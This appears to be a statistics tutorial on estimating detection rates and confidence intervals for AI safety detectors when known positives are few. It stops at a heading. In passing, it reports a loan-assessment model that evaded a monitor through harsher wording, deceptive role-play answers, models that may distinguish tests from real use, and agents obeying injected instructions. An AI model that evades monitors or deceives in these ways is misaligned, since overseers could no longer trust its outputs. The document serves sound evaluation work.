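# Reporting detector performance when known positive cases are few

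## What a detector's score rests on

A detector gives each case a score and flags the cases that score above a threshold. In AI safety, a case may be a conversation in which a language model may have deceived its user, a trained model that may carry a backdoor (a planted response to a secret trigger), or an evaluation run that may have gone wrong. Developers measure how good a detector is by running it on cases whose status they already know. A known positive is a case that someone has established to be an instance of what the detector looks for, and a known negative is a case established not to be one. Known negatives are usually plentiful, but known positives are scarce when the detector looks for something rare. A published detection rate of 90% may therefore come from a test with only ten known positives, nine of which the detector flagged.

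A detector raises an alarm when a case's score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more positives but raises more false alarms, so a detector that ranks cases well can still fail at a threshold that keeps false alarms to a level its operators can handle. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. One monitor had to predict whether an AI agent would obey a hostile instruction it had just read in a tool's output. Given one attempt where the agent obeyed and one where it did not, the monitor scored the first higher about 92% of the time. Yet at a threshold fixed in advance to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positives beforehand and so labelled the test "support-insufficient",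 as the rule required whatever the result.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has 30 known positives and 1,000 known negatives. The positives come from five sources, with six cases from each. A source is the model, incident, team or method that produced a group of related positives. The team makes a split, dividing the labelled cases into a training part and a test part. In the split behind the team's headline result, the test part has ten positives. The detector catches nine of them and flags 20 of the 1,000 negatives.

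| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positives | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Known negatives | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Machine-learning papers call this two-by-two table a confusion matrix. They call its four counts true positives (9), false negatives (1), false positives (20) and true negatives (980).

The team also scored each of the 30 positives once with a detector that had not trained on that case. These detectors caught 21 of the 30, or 70%. The gap between 90% and 70% comes from how the team picked its headline split, and a later section explains how.

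The example assumes throughout that whether the detector catches a case does not depend on which other cases it trained on. In practice, a new training set can change the verdict on a borderline case. Under the assumption, the detector catches 21 of the 30 positives and misses nine, and a split only decides which of them land in the test part. The headline split's ten test positives included nine of the 21 catches, so the other 20 positives must contain 12 catches and eight misses, a rate of 60%.

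### Which cases each rate uses

The detection rate is the share of positives that the detector flags, here 9 of 10. Other fields call it sensitivity, recall or the true positive rate. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of negatives that the detector flags, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Some papers report its complement, specificity, which is 98% here.

Precision answers a different question: of the cases that the detector flagged, how many were positives? Here the answer is 9 of 29, or 31%. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of positives among all cases where the detector is in use. With base rate *b*, detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*,

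$$\text{precision} = \frac{bD}{bD + (1-b)F}.$$

The test part has a base rate of about 1% because the team happened to have ten positives and 1,000 negatives. In real use, the same detector would have a precision of 83% if one case in ten were positive, but only 4% if one in a thousand were. At 4%, a reviewer would go through more than twenty flags to find one real case. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate behind it. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm, gives precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It calculates precision cautiously, using the low end of the plausible detection rates and the high end of the plausible false-alarm rates.

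The detection rate uses only the top row of the table, which holds the positive cases. One more miss would lower it from 90% to 80%, whereas one more false alarm would raise the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point. If the team collected another 99,000 negatives, it would know the false-alarm rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point, but the detection rate would still be nine out of ten. The size of the whole test set, which papers tend to emphasize, therefore doesn't show how precise the detection rate is. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of 2,000 texts, 300 of which show the feature in question, so the sample size for the detection rate is 300. Similarly, the false-alarm rate uses only the negatives. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of monitors that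 check the reasoning of language models, some comparisons use only traces with a genuine error, so they can support a detection rate but not a false-alarm rate.

The size of a test set can hide how few records it has of one class. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector of prompt injection, instructions that an attacker hides in text a model will read. The test set had 659 records, and the headline detection rate of 99.4% was measured on the 311 that were plainly malicious. Another six records were labelled "suspicious", the ambiguous class, and the detector recognised one of them. The confidence interval for that one-in-six rate runs from 3% to 56%.

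A precision estimate is also uncertain when the detector raises few flags. Flater (2019), in *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems*, describes a test that flags only one item in a whole sample and happens to be right. Its estimated precision is 100%, but with only one flag, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 100%, however large the sample is.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

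A detector that catches nine out of ten positives may have a true rate well below 90%. The true rate is the share it would catch if the team could test every case of this kind. If that rate were 70%, ten positives drawn at random would still give nine or ten catches about 15% of the time. If it were 50%, that would happen about 1% of the time. Nine out of ten is therefore good evidence against a true rate of 50%, but poor evidence against one of 70%.

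A confidence interval expresses this reasoning as a range. The 95% in a 95% interval describes how the method performs over many draws. If the team repeatedly drew ten new positives from the same supply and computed an interval from each draw by the same method, about 95 in every 100 intervals should contain the true rate. Any single interval either contains it or does not, and the team cannot tell which.

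Coverage is the share of samples in which a method's interval contains the true rate, and it can fall below the advertised 95%. Anglin tested this by simulation, drawing samples of 10 to 250 cases from populations with known rates. The textbook formula and the simplest resampling method did worst, with coverage sometimes far below 95%, while the Wilson interval and some others did better. In an informal search of psychology articles that used large language models and gave performance figures, Anglin also found that fewer than half reported any uncertainty.

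All of this assumes that the known positives are a random sample of the cases the detector is meant to find. An interval accounts only for the random variation from that sampling.

### How few positives there are in practice

A detector may be tested on only ten positives. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses ten backdoored and ten clean models per data set, and each positive is a whole model that had to be trained. When the positives are a model's own mistakes, they become scarcer as the model improves. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which compares detectors of reasoning errors, has as few as 80 errors for one model on a set of school mathematics problems.

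Even a large benchmark can contain few positive cases. A language model asked who runs a certain company may name the previous chief executive, although it gives the current one if the question mentions a date. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) call this a temporal conflict in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They built 8,746 records of such handovers, ran four small open-weight models on them, and trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to detect the conflicts. The test set had 1,337 records, of which 32, 39, 71 or 87 were positive, depending on the model.

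For the model with 71 positives, the detector caught 16 of them and wrongly flagged 130 of 1,266 negatives. Its detection rate was 23% (95% interval 11% to 35%) and its false-alarm rate was 10% (7% to 14%), so the detection rate is much less precise. For the model with 32 positives, the detector caught only one, and Hossain and colleagues treat that result as descriptive only. The detectors were weak in any case, though more positives would have shown more precisely how weak. Hossain and colleagues consider detecting these conflicts an unsolved problem.

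Medical researchers have dealt with the problem of few positive cases for longer. About 1% of the children who see a family doctor for chronic stomach and bowel complaints have inflammatory bowel disease. Holtman, Berger and colleagues point out in *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations* that a study of 6,146 such children would yield only about 61 cases. If a test caught 49 of the 61, its detection rate of 80% would have an interval from 70% to 90%. Halving the width of that interval takes roughly four times as many cases, or some 24,000 children.

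### Positives that nobody can label with confidence

Hossain and colleagues could compute which of their records were positives, but for strategic deception, even identifying the positives is in doubt. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind define strategic deception as a system's systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Labeling a transcript as positive therefore requires a claim about what the model believed and wanted, and they argue that the field currently lacks examples for which anyone can make that claim with confidence.

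Some apparent deception may be reflex. One example is a model trained to assess loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The transcript alone does not show whether the model planned to conceal something or training simply gave it a habit of harsher wording.

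Other examples may be role-play. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the President whether documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer that counts as dishonest, but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt identified Gemini as Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to convince it otherwise. If Gemini had in some sense come to believe this, its false statement about its identity was honest.

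Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and find each useful but insufficient. A detector could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, but someone must still establish what the model believes. Fine-tuning a model to hold a chosen belief requires the same check. Deceptive-looking behaviour "in the wild" involves real actions, which are better evidence than talk but have more possible explanations. Labels can come from the model's written reasoning when it states an intent to deceive. This works for present models, but it labels any deception that the model does not write down as negative, so the measured detection rate covers only deception stated in the reasoning. The last option is to train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalises to serious ones. This may work, but they object that no one can currently test whether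 it has.

The argument applies most strongly to the narrow target, strategic deception. Labelled positives are far easier to produce for scripted lies, and a detector that catches those may well be worth having. Smith and colleagues do not think the obstacles are insurmountable. But *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception benchmarks published a year later, still lists detecting strategic deception as a priority gap. It adds that standard benchmarks may not elicit such deception from models that can tell a test from real use. For now, developers have to choose between a few positives of roughly the right kind and many of a doubtful kind, and a headline score rarely shows which they chose.

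Anyone who meets a claim like "90% detection" should first ask how many positives it is based on, because the uncertainty of the figure depends on that number. They should also ask whether the figure was selected, for example as the best of several splits that the team tried, and where the positives came from. The positives may be cases that came to light because an earlier detector could catch them, or cases that an opponent picked to get past this one.

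## Counting the known positives before computing anything

The number of positives behind a detection rate depends on what the team counts as one case. The usual formulas for an interval on a rate assume a binomial count, meaning a fixed number of independently drawn cases, each of which the detector either catches or misses. A folder of labelled transcripts seldom meets these assumptions. Before computing an interval, the team has to define a case, allow for cases that resemble each other, freeze the detector and decide what to do with doubtful labels.

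### What counts as one case

A case can be a transcript, a conversation, a model or an incident, and the right choice depends on the claim. If the team reports the share of deceptive conversations its detector catches, the unit is the conversation, even if the detector scores every message separately. If the claim is about backdoored models, the unit is the model, so a thousand prompts run on one backdoored model still count as one positive. Similarly, ten near-identical lies from reruns of the same prompt are closer to one case than to ten.

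Negatives need to be counted in the same unit as positives, because reporting a detection rate per conversation beside a false-alarm rate per message makes the detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, and the team treats a conversation as flagged when any message in it is. If the false alarms were independent, a harmless conversation of 20 messages would have a 33% chance of being flagged. Real false alarms tend to cluster in certain conversations, so the figure would probably be lower, but still well above 2%.

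Network security has the same problem, because one attack can leave thousands of records. In *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) re-examined published tests of intrusion detectors. They warn that related packets or sessions can produce many records but fewer independent observations, and that readers cannot work out the number of independent observations from a table of totals.

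### Positives that share a source

The worked example has 30 positives from five sources, six from each. If one source is a model that lies in a style the detector handles badly, the detector may miss all six of its lies. The correlation within a source, *r*, measures how strongly results from the same source tend to agree. It is 0 when the result for one case gives no information about the others from that source, and 1 when the detector always catches all of a source's cases or misses all of them.

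To see what this costs, write 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, and let *v* be the variance of one such result. The total for a source with *m* cases has variance *mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv*, where the second term comes from the pairs of related cases. If the sources are independent of one another, the detection rate over all *n* cases has variance

$$\frac{v}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr].$$

With independent cases the variance would be *v* divided by their number. The related cases therefore carry as much information as

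$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. This is the effective number of positives. Medical statisticians call the divisor the design effect, and *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the same formula for patients who share a clinic. With *m* = 6 and *r* = 0.5 the divisor is 3.5, so the 30 positives are worth about 8.6. The margin of error is nearly twice what 30 independent cases would give. To carry this into an interval, the team keeps the rate and shrinks the count: 21 catches out of 30 become 6 out of 8.6.

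| Correlation within a source | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of the 30 positives | 30 | 20 | 12 | 8.6 | 6 | 5 |

At a correlation of 1, only the number of sources matters. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that measuring a second subject adds nothing when all members of a group are identical. If the ten test positives in the headline split included two from each source, they would be equivalent to about 6.7 independent positives at *r* = 0.5.

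The formula assumes sources of equal size. If one source had supplied 26 of the 30 positives and the other four one each, the average would still be six per source, but the effective number would drop to about 2.5. The correlation measures how similar the detector's catches and misses are within a source, not how similar the wording is, so it can differ between two detectors tested on the same cases. Negatives can share sources too. If 1,000 negatives come in 50 groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.1, their effective number is about 345.

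This is difficult because *r* is unknown, and five sources provide very little information about it. Suppose the 21 catches were split across the sources as 6, 6, 5, 3 and 1. The standard estimate of *r*, which compares variation between sources with variation within them, is then 0.46. Moving one catch from the last source to the fourth would raise the estimate to 0.65, while moving one from the fourth to the last would lower it to 0.40.

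*Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to calculate an interval for an intraclass correlation. One of them is exact when the measurements follow a normal distribution. For five sources of six cases each and an estimate of 0.5, it gives a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.91, so the effective number of cases could be anywhere from 5 to 17. Catches and misses do not follow a normal distribution, so this range is only a rough guide. *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes* cites the statisticians Donner and Klar, who advise against treating estimates from fewer than about 40 groups as stable.

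More cases from the same few sources help less than cases from new sources would. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* describes how a trial with ten groups of about 50 people and a within-group correlation near 0.10 might only narrow a proportion to between 30% and 70%.

It is sensible to report the effective number for several values of *r*. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* surveyed 536 people in 12 class sections but did not record each person's section. Its authors could not estimate *r*, so they assumed values from 0.01 to 0.10, which gave effective sizes from 373 down to 100. They add that these figures show how clustering could affect the results but do not correct for it. A detector team that records the source of each positive can do better, for instance by holding out whole sources when it splits the data.

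### Freezing the detector and its threshold

The threshold has to be final before the detector scores the test positives, as the worked example assumes. Suppose a team instead looks at the scores of its ten test positives and sets the threshold just below the ninth highest. The detector will then catch nine out of ten, however good or bad it is.

Ten scores divide the scale into 11 gaps, including the ones above the highest and below the lowest. If new positives come from the same source and no scores tie, a new one is equally likely to land in any gap. Nine of the 11 gaps lie above the ninth-highest score, so a threshold set there should detect 9/11, or 82%, of new positives on average. The reported 90% is eight points too high on average, and in about 15% of such tests the true rate would be below 70%.

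A useless detector would also flag about 82% of the negatives, so its false positive rate would expose it. Most teams that tune a threshold therefore weigh both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, a tenth of whom had major depression, and treated the pool as the whole population. In that population, a cutoff of 8 points on the questionnaire gave the highest sum of detection rate and specificity, with a detection rate of 80.4%. They then drew 1,000 samples of 100 people each, typically including about ten with depression, and chose the best cutoff for each sample separately.

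The chosen cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21, and the cutoff was 8 in only 17% of the studies. On average, the studies overstated the detection rate by 6.4 percentage points, while specificity was within one point of the true value. With 1,000 people per study, the overstatement fell to 1.8 points. When every study used a cutoff of 8, the average detection rate was within a point of the true one even in the smallest studies. Tuning the cutoff most biases the rate calculated from the fewest cases. Levis and colleagues point out that researchers can mistake the variation in cutoffs for a real difference between groups of patients, and then recommend a separate cutoff for each group.

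Because negatives are plentiful, a team can set its threshold without using any positives. It can set some negatives aside, choose the score that a fixed share of them exceed, and measure the false-alarm rate on the rest. Before looking at the results, the team should freeze the threshold and anything else someone might adjust afterwards, such as the preprocessing, the network layer a monitor reads, or the rule that turns message scores into a verdict on a conversation. The team can still explore other thresholds later if it labels those figures as exploratory.

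### Doubtful labels

With ten positives, one wrong label can matter as much as one more miss. In the headline split, the detector caught nine and missed one. If one of the nine catches was not a positive, the detection rate becomes 8 of 9, or 89%, and the false alarms rise from 20 to 21. If the missed case was the mislabeled one, the rate becomes 9 of 9, or 100%. A team will be tempted to make the second correction, because a miss gives it a reason to recheck that label but not the other nine. People who have not seen the detector's scores should therefore decide the labels.

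Errors among the negatives can do more harm because there are so many more negatives. If only five of the 980 unflagged negatives (one in 196) were unrecognised positives, the detector would have caught 9 of 15 positives, or 60%. A reviewer who checks a random sample of the unflagged negatives may find none of the five.

Some cases stay ambiguous however carefully people read them. The secret service agent from the first section, who lied to the President but wrote stage directions for himself, is one. The team should report the rate twice, once with the ambiguous positives included and once with them left out of both rows. Suppose the detector caught nine of the ten test positives, and three of those nine are ambiguous. The rate is 90% with them and 86% (6 of 7) without them. If the ambiguous cases were instead two of the catches and the one miss, the rates would be 90% and 100%. The range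 between the two rates reflects uncertainty in the labels, and each rate also needs a confidence interval for sampling error.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues treat missing outcomes in a similar way. One article they examined reported 4,000 attacks, but its table accounted for only 3,985. They gave the detection rate as a range, 99.4% to 99.8%, that covers every possible outcome for the other 15, and they state that it is not a confidence interval. In a test with ten positives, a single missing outcome would make the range ten percentage points wide.

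### Counts that do not support an interval

The source of counts such as 9 and 10 determines whether an interval calculated from them is meaningful. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues based a rule for when to print an interval on this. They recovered 24 results from five articles, with each result representing one detector at one setting. They reported all the rates but sorted the intervals by where the counts came from.

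Four results came from tables that gave only percentages. Without the underlying counts, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues could not calculate confidence intervals, so they gave only the range that rounding allows. A printed false-alarm rate of 2%, for example, means a rate between 1.5% and 2.5%. Another 14 results had full counts, but the original articles described ten as training results and reported that the other four followed adjustments made after looking at the test data. One of those four showed only one miss in 443 attacks. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues moved the intervals for all 14 to a supplement and marked them as hypothetical. They kept the intervals for the remaining six results in the main text, with a warning that nobody had verified that the cases were independent.

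One weakness of the rule, which its authors partly acknowledge, is that an article may have made an adjustment without reporting it. An article that reports its adjustment can therefore lose its interval, while one that leaves it out keeps the interval.

### What the reporting lists cover

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, brought about 25 researchers together in February 2026 to discuss deception detection. They voted on what a paper about a detector should document, and *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) lists five points that came out as essential:

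- how the researchers established whether the model was really lying;
- what assumptions the method depends on;
- whether it works on data unlike its training data;
- what exactly it is meant to detect, for example deceptive intent or statements the model knows to be false;
- what kinds of input they tested it on.

Seven participants thought it essential to state the intended balance between false alarms and misses, five thought it only good to have, and two thought it neither. One suggested requiring it only for deployed detectors. None of the five essential points covers the number of positives or the uncertainty of the rate.

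Medicine has a longer list, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), with 30 items for any study of a diagnostic test's accuracy. Several match the workshop's points, such as the method for establishing who has the disease and the reason for choosing it. Others are missing from the workshop's list, including the intended sample size and how the researchers arrived at it, the full two-by-two table, and the precision of each estimate. *STARD 2015* also covers how the researchers found their cases, which cutoffs they set beforehand, how they handled indeterminate results, and whether the people judging the disease knew the test result. It gives performance on unfamiliar data less weight than the workshop did, mentioning it only as a limitation to discuss. No item explicitly covers cases that share a source, so a team could follow every item and still present its 30 positives as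 independent.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah et al., 2025) extends STARD to AI-based tests with a minimum set of criteria. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, its additions include the origin of the data, the annotation procedure and evaluation on outside data. Such lists improve reporting only slowly. After the first STARD list came out in 2003, studies reported on average just 1.4 more of its items than before.

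A detector team can meet most of these requirements by keeping a short record for each positive. The team should fill in the first five rows when it adds the case to its collection, because that information is hard to reconstruct later.

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One conversation |
| Source | Model C, which supplied six positives |
| How the case came to light | A user complaint; no version of the detector was involved |
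| Evidence for the label, and who judged it | Written reasoning states the intent; two reviewers who had not seen the score |
| Label status | Clear (or ambiguous, with the reason) |
| Use | Test only; no part in training or in setting the threshold |
| Threshold, and the date the team fixed it | 0.80, fixed on 3 March, before scoring |
| Score and result | 0.74, missed |

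## Putting a confidence interval on the detection rate

Once a team has counted its positives and frozen its threshold, it can calculate a 95% confidence interval from the number of positives the detector caught and the total number of positives. In the worked example, the detector caught 9 of 10 positives in the headline split, and 21 of 30 when the team scored every positive once. There are several methods for calculating the interval. With thousands of cases they give nearly the same result, but with ten the lower end can differ by 16 percentage points between methods, and the most familiar method performs worst.

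### The textbook interval

Write *x* for the number of catches, *n* for the number of positives and *p* for the true detection rate. The observed rate is *p̂* = *x*/*n*. Over repeated samples it varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Nobody knows *p*, so the textbook method substitutes the observed rate and goes *z* = 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, because that distance encloses the middle 95% of a normal curve:

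$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

This is the Wald interval. For 9 catches out of 10 it gives 0.90 ± 0.19, or 0.71 to 1.09. A detection rate can't exceed 1, and cutting the interval off there still leaves the lower end too high. When the detector catches all 10, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval runs from 1 to 1, even though ten cases can't prove that the detector never misses.

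For a given true rate, anyone can calculate the coverage exactly. McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, write it as a sum over every possible number of catches:

$$C(n,p)=\sum_{x=0}^{n}\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}\,\mathbf 1\,(L_x\le p\le U_x).$$

Here *L* and *U* are the ends of the interval that the method gives for *x* catches, and the last factor is 1 if that interval contains the true rate and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true rate is 0.9 and the team has ten positives. The Wald intervals for six, seven, eight and nine catches contain 0.9, though the interval for six barely does, ending at 0.904. These outcomes have probabilities of 1.1%, 5.7%, 19.4% and 38.7%, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from perfect scores, which a detector this good achieves 35% of the time.

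More positives improve the interval's coverage, but not steadily. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example with a true rate of 0.5%, which by symmetry also describes a detector that catches 99.5% of its positives. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 cases and then falls to 79.2% at 592. With 592 positives, the interval for a single miss starts just above 99.5%, so it no longer contains the true rate. Coverage jumps like this because the number of catches can only be a whole number.

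Textbooks usually add a condition, such as at least five expected catches and five expected misses. Ten positives at a true rate of 90% give one expected miss, so the headline split fails the condition. Meeting it would not help much. Fifty positives at the same true rate give exactly five expected misses, yet coverage is still only 88%. Brown and colleagues prove that under this condition the worst-case coverage is no better than 87.5%, even as the sample grows without limit. The team also cannot check the condition, because it depends on the unknown true rate.

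### Deriving the Wilson interval

The Wald interval goes wrong when it uses the observed rate to judge how much the observed rate varies. The Wilson interval avoids this by taking each candidate rate in turn. If the true rate were *p*, the standard deviation would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with no estimate needed. The score test rejects *p* if the observed rate lies more than 1.96 of these standard deviations away from it. The Wilson interval consists of all the rates that the test does not reject, meaning those for which

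$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

To find them, square both sides and multiply by *n*:

$$n(\hat p-p)^2\le z^2p(1-p).$$

Expanding and collecting the powers of *p* gives a quadratic:

$$(n+z^2)\,p^2-(2n\hat p+z^2)\,p+n\hat p^2\le 0.$$

The inequality holds between the two roots, which are the ends of the interval:

$$p=\frac{2n\hat p+z^2\pm z\sqrt{z^2+4n\hat p(1-\hat p)}}{2(n+z^2)}.$$

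With 9 of 10 cases caught and *z*² = 3.84, the quadratic is 13.84*p*² − 21.84*p* + 8.1. Its roots are (21.84 ± 5.35)/27.68, or 0.60 and 0.98. The interval extends 30 points below the observed 90% but only eight above it, because results on ten cases vary much more when the true rate is 60% than when it is 99%. Nine catches are therefore barely compatible with a true rate of 60%, while even one miss is evidence against a rate of 99%.

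The midpoint of the interval is (*x* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²), which is roughly the rate the team would get after adding two imaginary catches and two imaginary misses. For 9 catches in 10 cases, the midpoint is 0.79, below the observed rate of 0.90, and this difference shrinks as the number of real cases grows.

The same formula gives an interval of 0.52 to 0.83 for 21 detections among 30 positives. This interval is 31 points wide, compared with 39 for the headline split, and covers lower values. No interval formula corrects for the way the team picked its headline split. For comparison, 20 false alarms among 1,000 negatives give a Wilson interval of 1.3% to 3.1%, which is less than two points wide.

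The 30 positives came from only five sources, and at a within-source correlation of 0.5 they provide about as much information as 8.6 independent cases. Putting *n* = 8.6 and *p̂* = 0.7 into the formula widens the interval to 0.38 to 0.90, so the team cannot rule out that the detector misses most positives.

This substitution is an approximation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, advises against using an effective sample size in the Clopper-Pearson interval described below, because that method requires a whole number of independent trials. She recommends modeling the dependence directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which the detection rate varies between sources. The substitution is easier to defend in the Wilson formula, which uses the sample size only to set the variance of the observed rate. The effective sample size corrects that variance.

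Even 0.38 to 0.90 is probably too narrow, because it treats the correlation as known. A common adjustment is to replace 1.96 with the matching value from Student's *t* distribution, which is larger when there are few sources. For five sources that value is 2.78, and the interval becomes 0.28 to 0.93.

### Clopper-Pearson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. For 9 of 10, its lower end is the rate at which nine or more catches would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which nine or fewer would. Spreadsheets and statistical software can find both ends from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. With *B*(*q*; *a*, *b*) for the point below which a share *q* of the curve lies, the interval is

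$$\bigl[B(0.025;\,x,\,n-x+1),\;\; B(0.975;\,x+1,\,n-x)\bigr].$$

For 9 detections out of 10, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.555 to 0.997. It guarantees coverage of at least 95%, whatever the true rate, but is wider as a result. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and would use it only where someone insists on that guarantee. McGrath and Burke report that measuring a rate of 10% to within four points either way takes about 220 cases with the Wilson interval and about 300 with Clopper-Pearson. The same figures apply to a detector that misses 10% of its positives.

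The Jeffreys interval starts from Bayesian reasoning. It describes what someone might believe about the rate before the test by a particular beta curve, with both parameters equal to ½, that favours no direction. The test result updates this curve, and the interval is the middle 95% of the updated one:

$$\bigl[B(0.025;\,x+\tfrac12,\,n-x+\tfrac12),\;\; B(0.975;\,x+\tfrac12,\,n-x+\tfrac12)\bigr].$$

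For 9 of 10, the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.99. Someone who accepts the starting curve can say that the rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range, which a confidence interval does not allow. The updated curve is also useful in later calculations. People who reject the starting curve still have a reason to use the interval, because it always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval and its average coverage is very close to 95% even in small samples. A perfect score is an exception, discussed below.

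The Agresti-Coull interval simplifies Wilson's. It takes the Wilson midpoint and applies the textbook formula there:

$$\tilde n=n+z^2,\qquad \tilde p=\frac{x+z^2/2}{\tilde n},\qquad \tilde p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}{\tilde n}}.$$

Rounding *z*² to 4 gives an easily remembered method, which is to add two catches and two misses and then use the textbook interval. For 9 catches out of 10, the result is 0.57 to 1.004, so the upper end still has to be cut off at 1. The interval is never narrower than Wilson's.

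The table compares the five methods. The last four columns give each method's exact coverage for ten positives at four possible true rates, calculated from the sum above.

| Interval | 9 of 10 | 21 of 30 | Coverage, true rate 70% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.71–1.09 | 0.54–0.86 | 84% | 65% | 40% | 18% |
| Wilson | 0.60–0.98 | 0.52–0.83 | 92% | 93% | 91% | 98% |
| Jeffreys | 0.62–0.99 | 0.52–0.84 | 92% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
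| Agresti-Coull | 0.57–1.00 | 0.52–0.83 | 95% | 93% | 99% | 98% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.55–1.00 | 0.51–0.85 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The Wald interval gets worse as the detector gets better, because better detectors get perfect scores more often. The other four intervals are usable. Wilson's coverage drops to 84% at a true rate of 98.3%, which the table doesn't include, because the interval for nine catches stops at 98.2%. Brown and colleagues show that such a dip exists near 0% and 100% for every sample size, and they offer a modified version that removes it.

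### What the comparisons recommend

Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40, and treat the choice between them as a matter of preference. They find that Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull perform about equally well above 40, and prefer Agresti-Coull there because it is the easiest to explain. Agresti and Coull, replying in the same journal issue, accepted the advice overall and said they would use Wilson in practice and keep their own interval for elementary teaching.

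Recommendations for small samples differ. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a guide from the US standards institute NIST on testing instruments such as radiation detectors, recommends exact or Bayesian methods for samples below 20 or 40, meaning Clopper-Pearson or an interval like Jeffreys. Brown and colleagues also recommend Jeffreys. The disagreement is mostly about whether the coverage of a 95% interval may sometimes dip below 95%. Brown and colleagues accept some dips if coverage is near 95% on average, while someone who certifies an instrument may want coverage never to fall below 95%.

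Simulations designed for AI evaluations support the same conclusion. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that automatically chooses statistical methods for small tests of AI systems. To set its defaults, Arawjo simulated pass-or-fail tests at 12 true pass rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 samples for each combination of rate and sample size. Seven of the 12 rates lie within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, so averages across the rates give a lot of weight to the range where good detectors operate.

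| Interval | Average coverage with 15 cases | Lowest coverage in any setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.6% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 89.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% | 95.0% |
| Wald | 69.1% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 16.6% |

The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals did about equally well. Arawjo made Wilson the default because he wanted a non-Bayesian method to match the rest of the package.

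The last row is for the bootstrap, which many machine-learning papers use. This method draws new samples of the same size from the results, with replacement, calculates the rate in each one, and uses the middle 95% of those rates as the interval. It works for almost any statistic without a formula. With 9 catches and 1 miss, the resampled rates mostly fall between 0.7 and 1.0. With 10 catches and no misses, every resample also has 10 catches, so the interval again runs from 1 to 1. For ten positives and a true rate of 90%, the basic bootstrap interval contains the true rate about 65% of the time, no better than Wald.

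Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 cases. For pass-or-fail data, even the best of the more elaborate versions averaged only 72% coverage at 15 cases. The basic version did better on samples from real benchmark results, with 86% coverage, but the Wilson interval reached 96% on the same data. In the main simulation, the basic bootstrap still averaged only 91% coverage at 100 cases.

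### Is ten too few for any interval?

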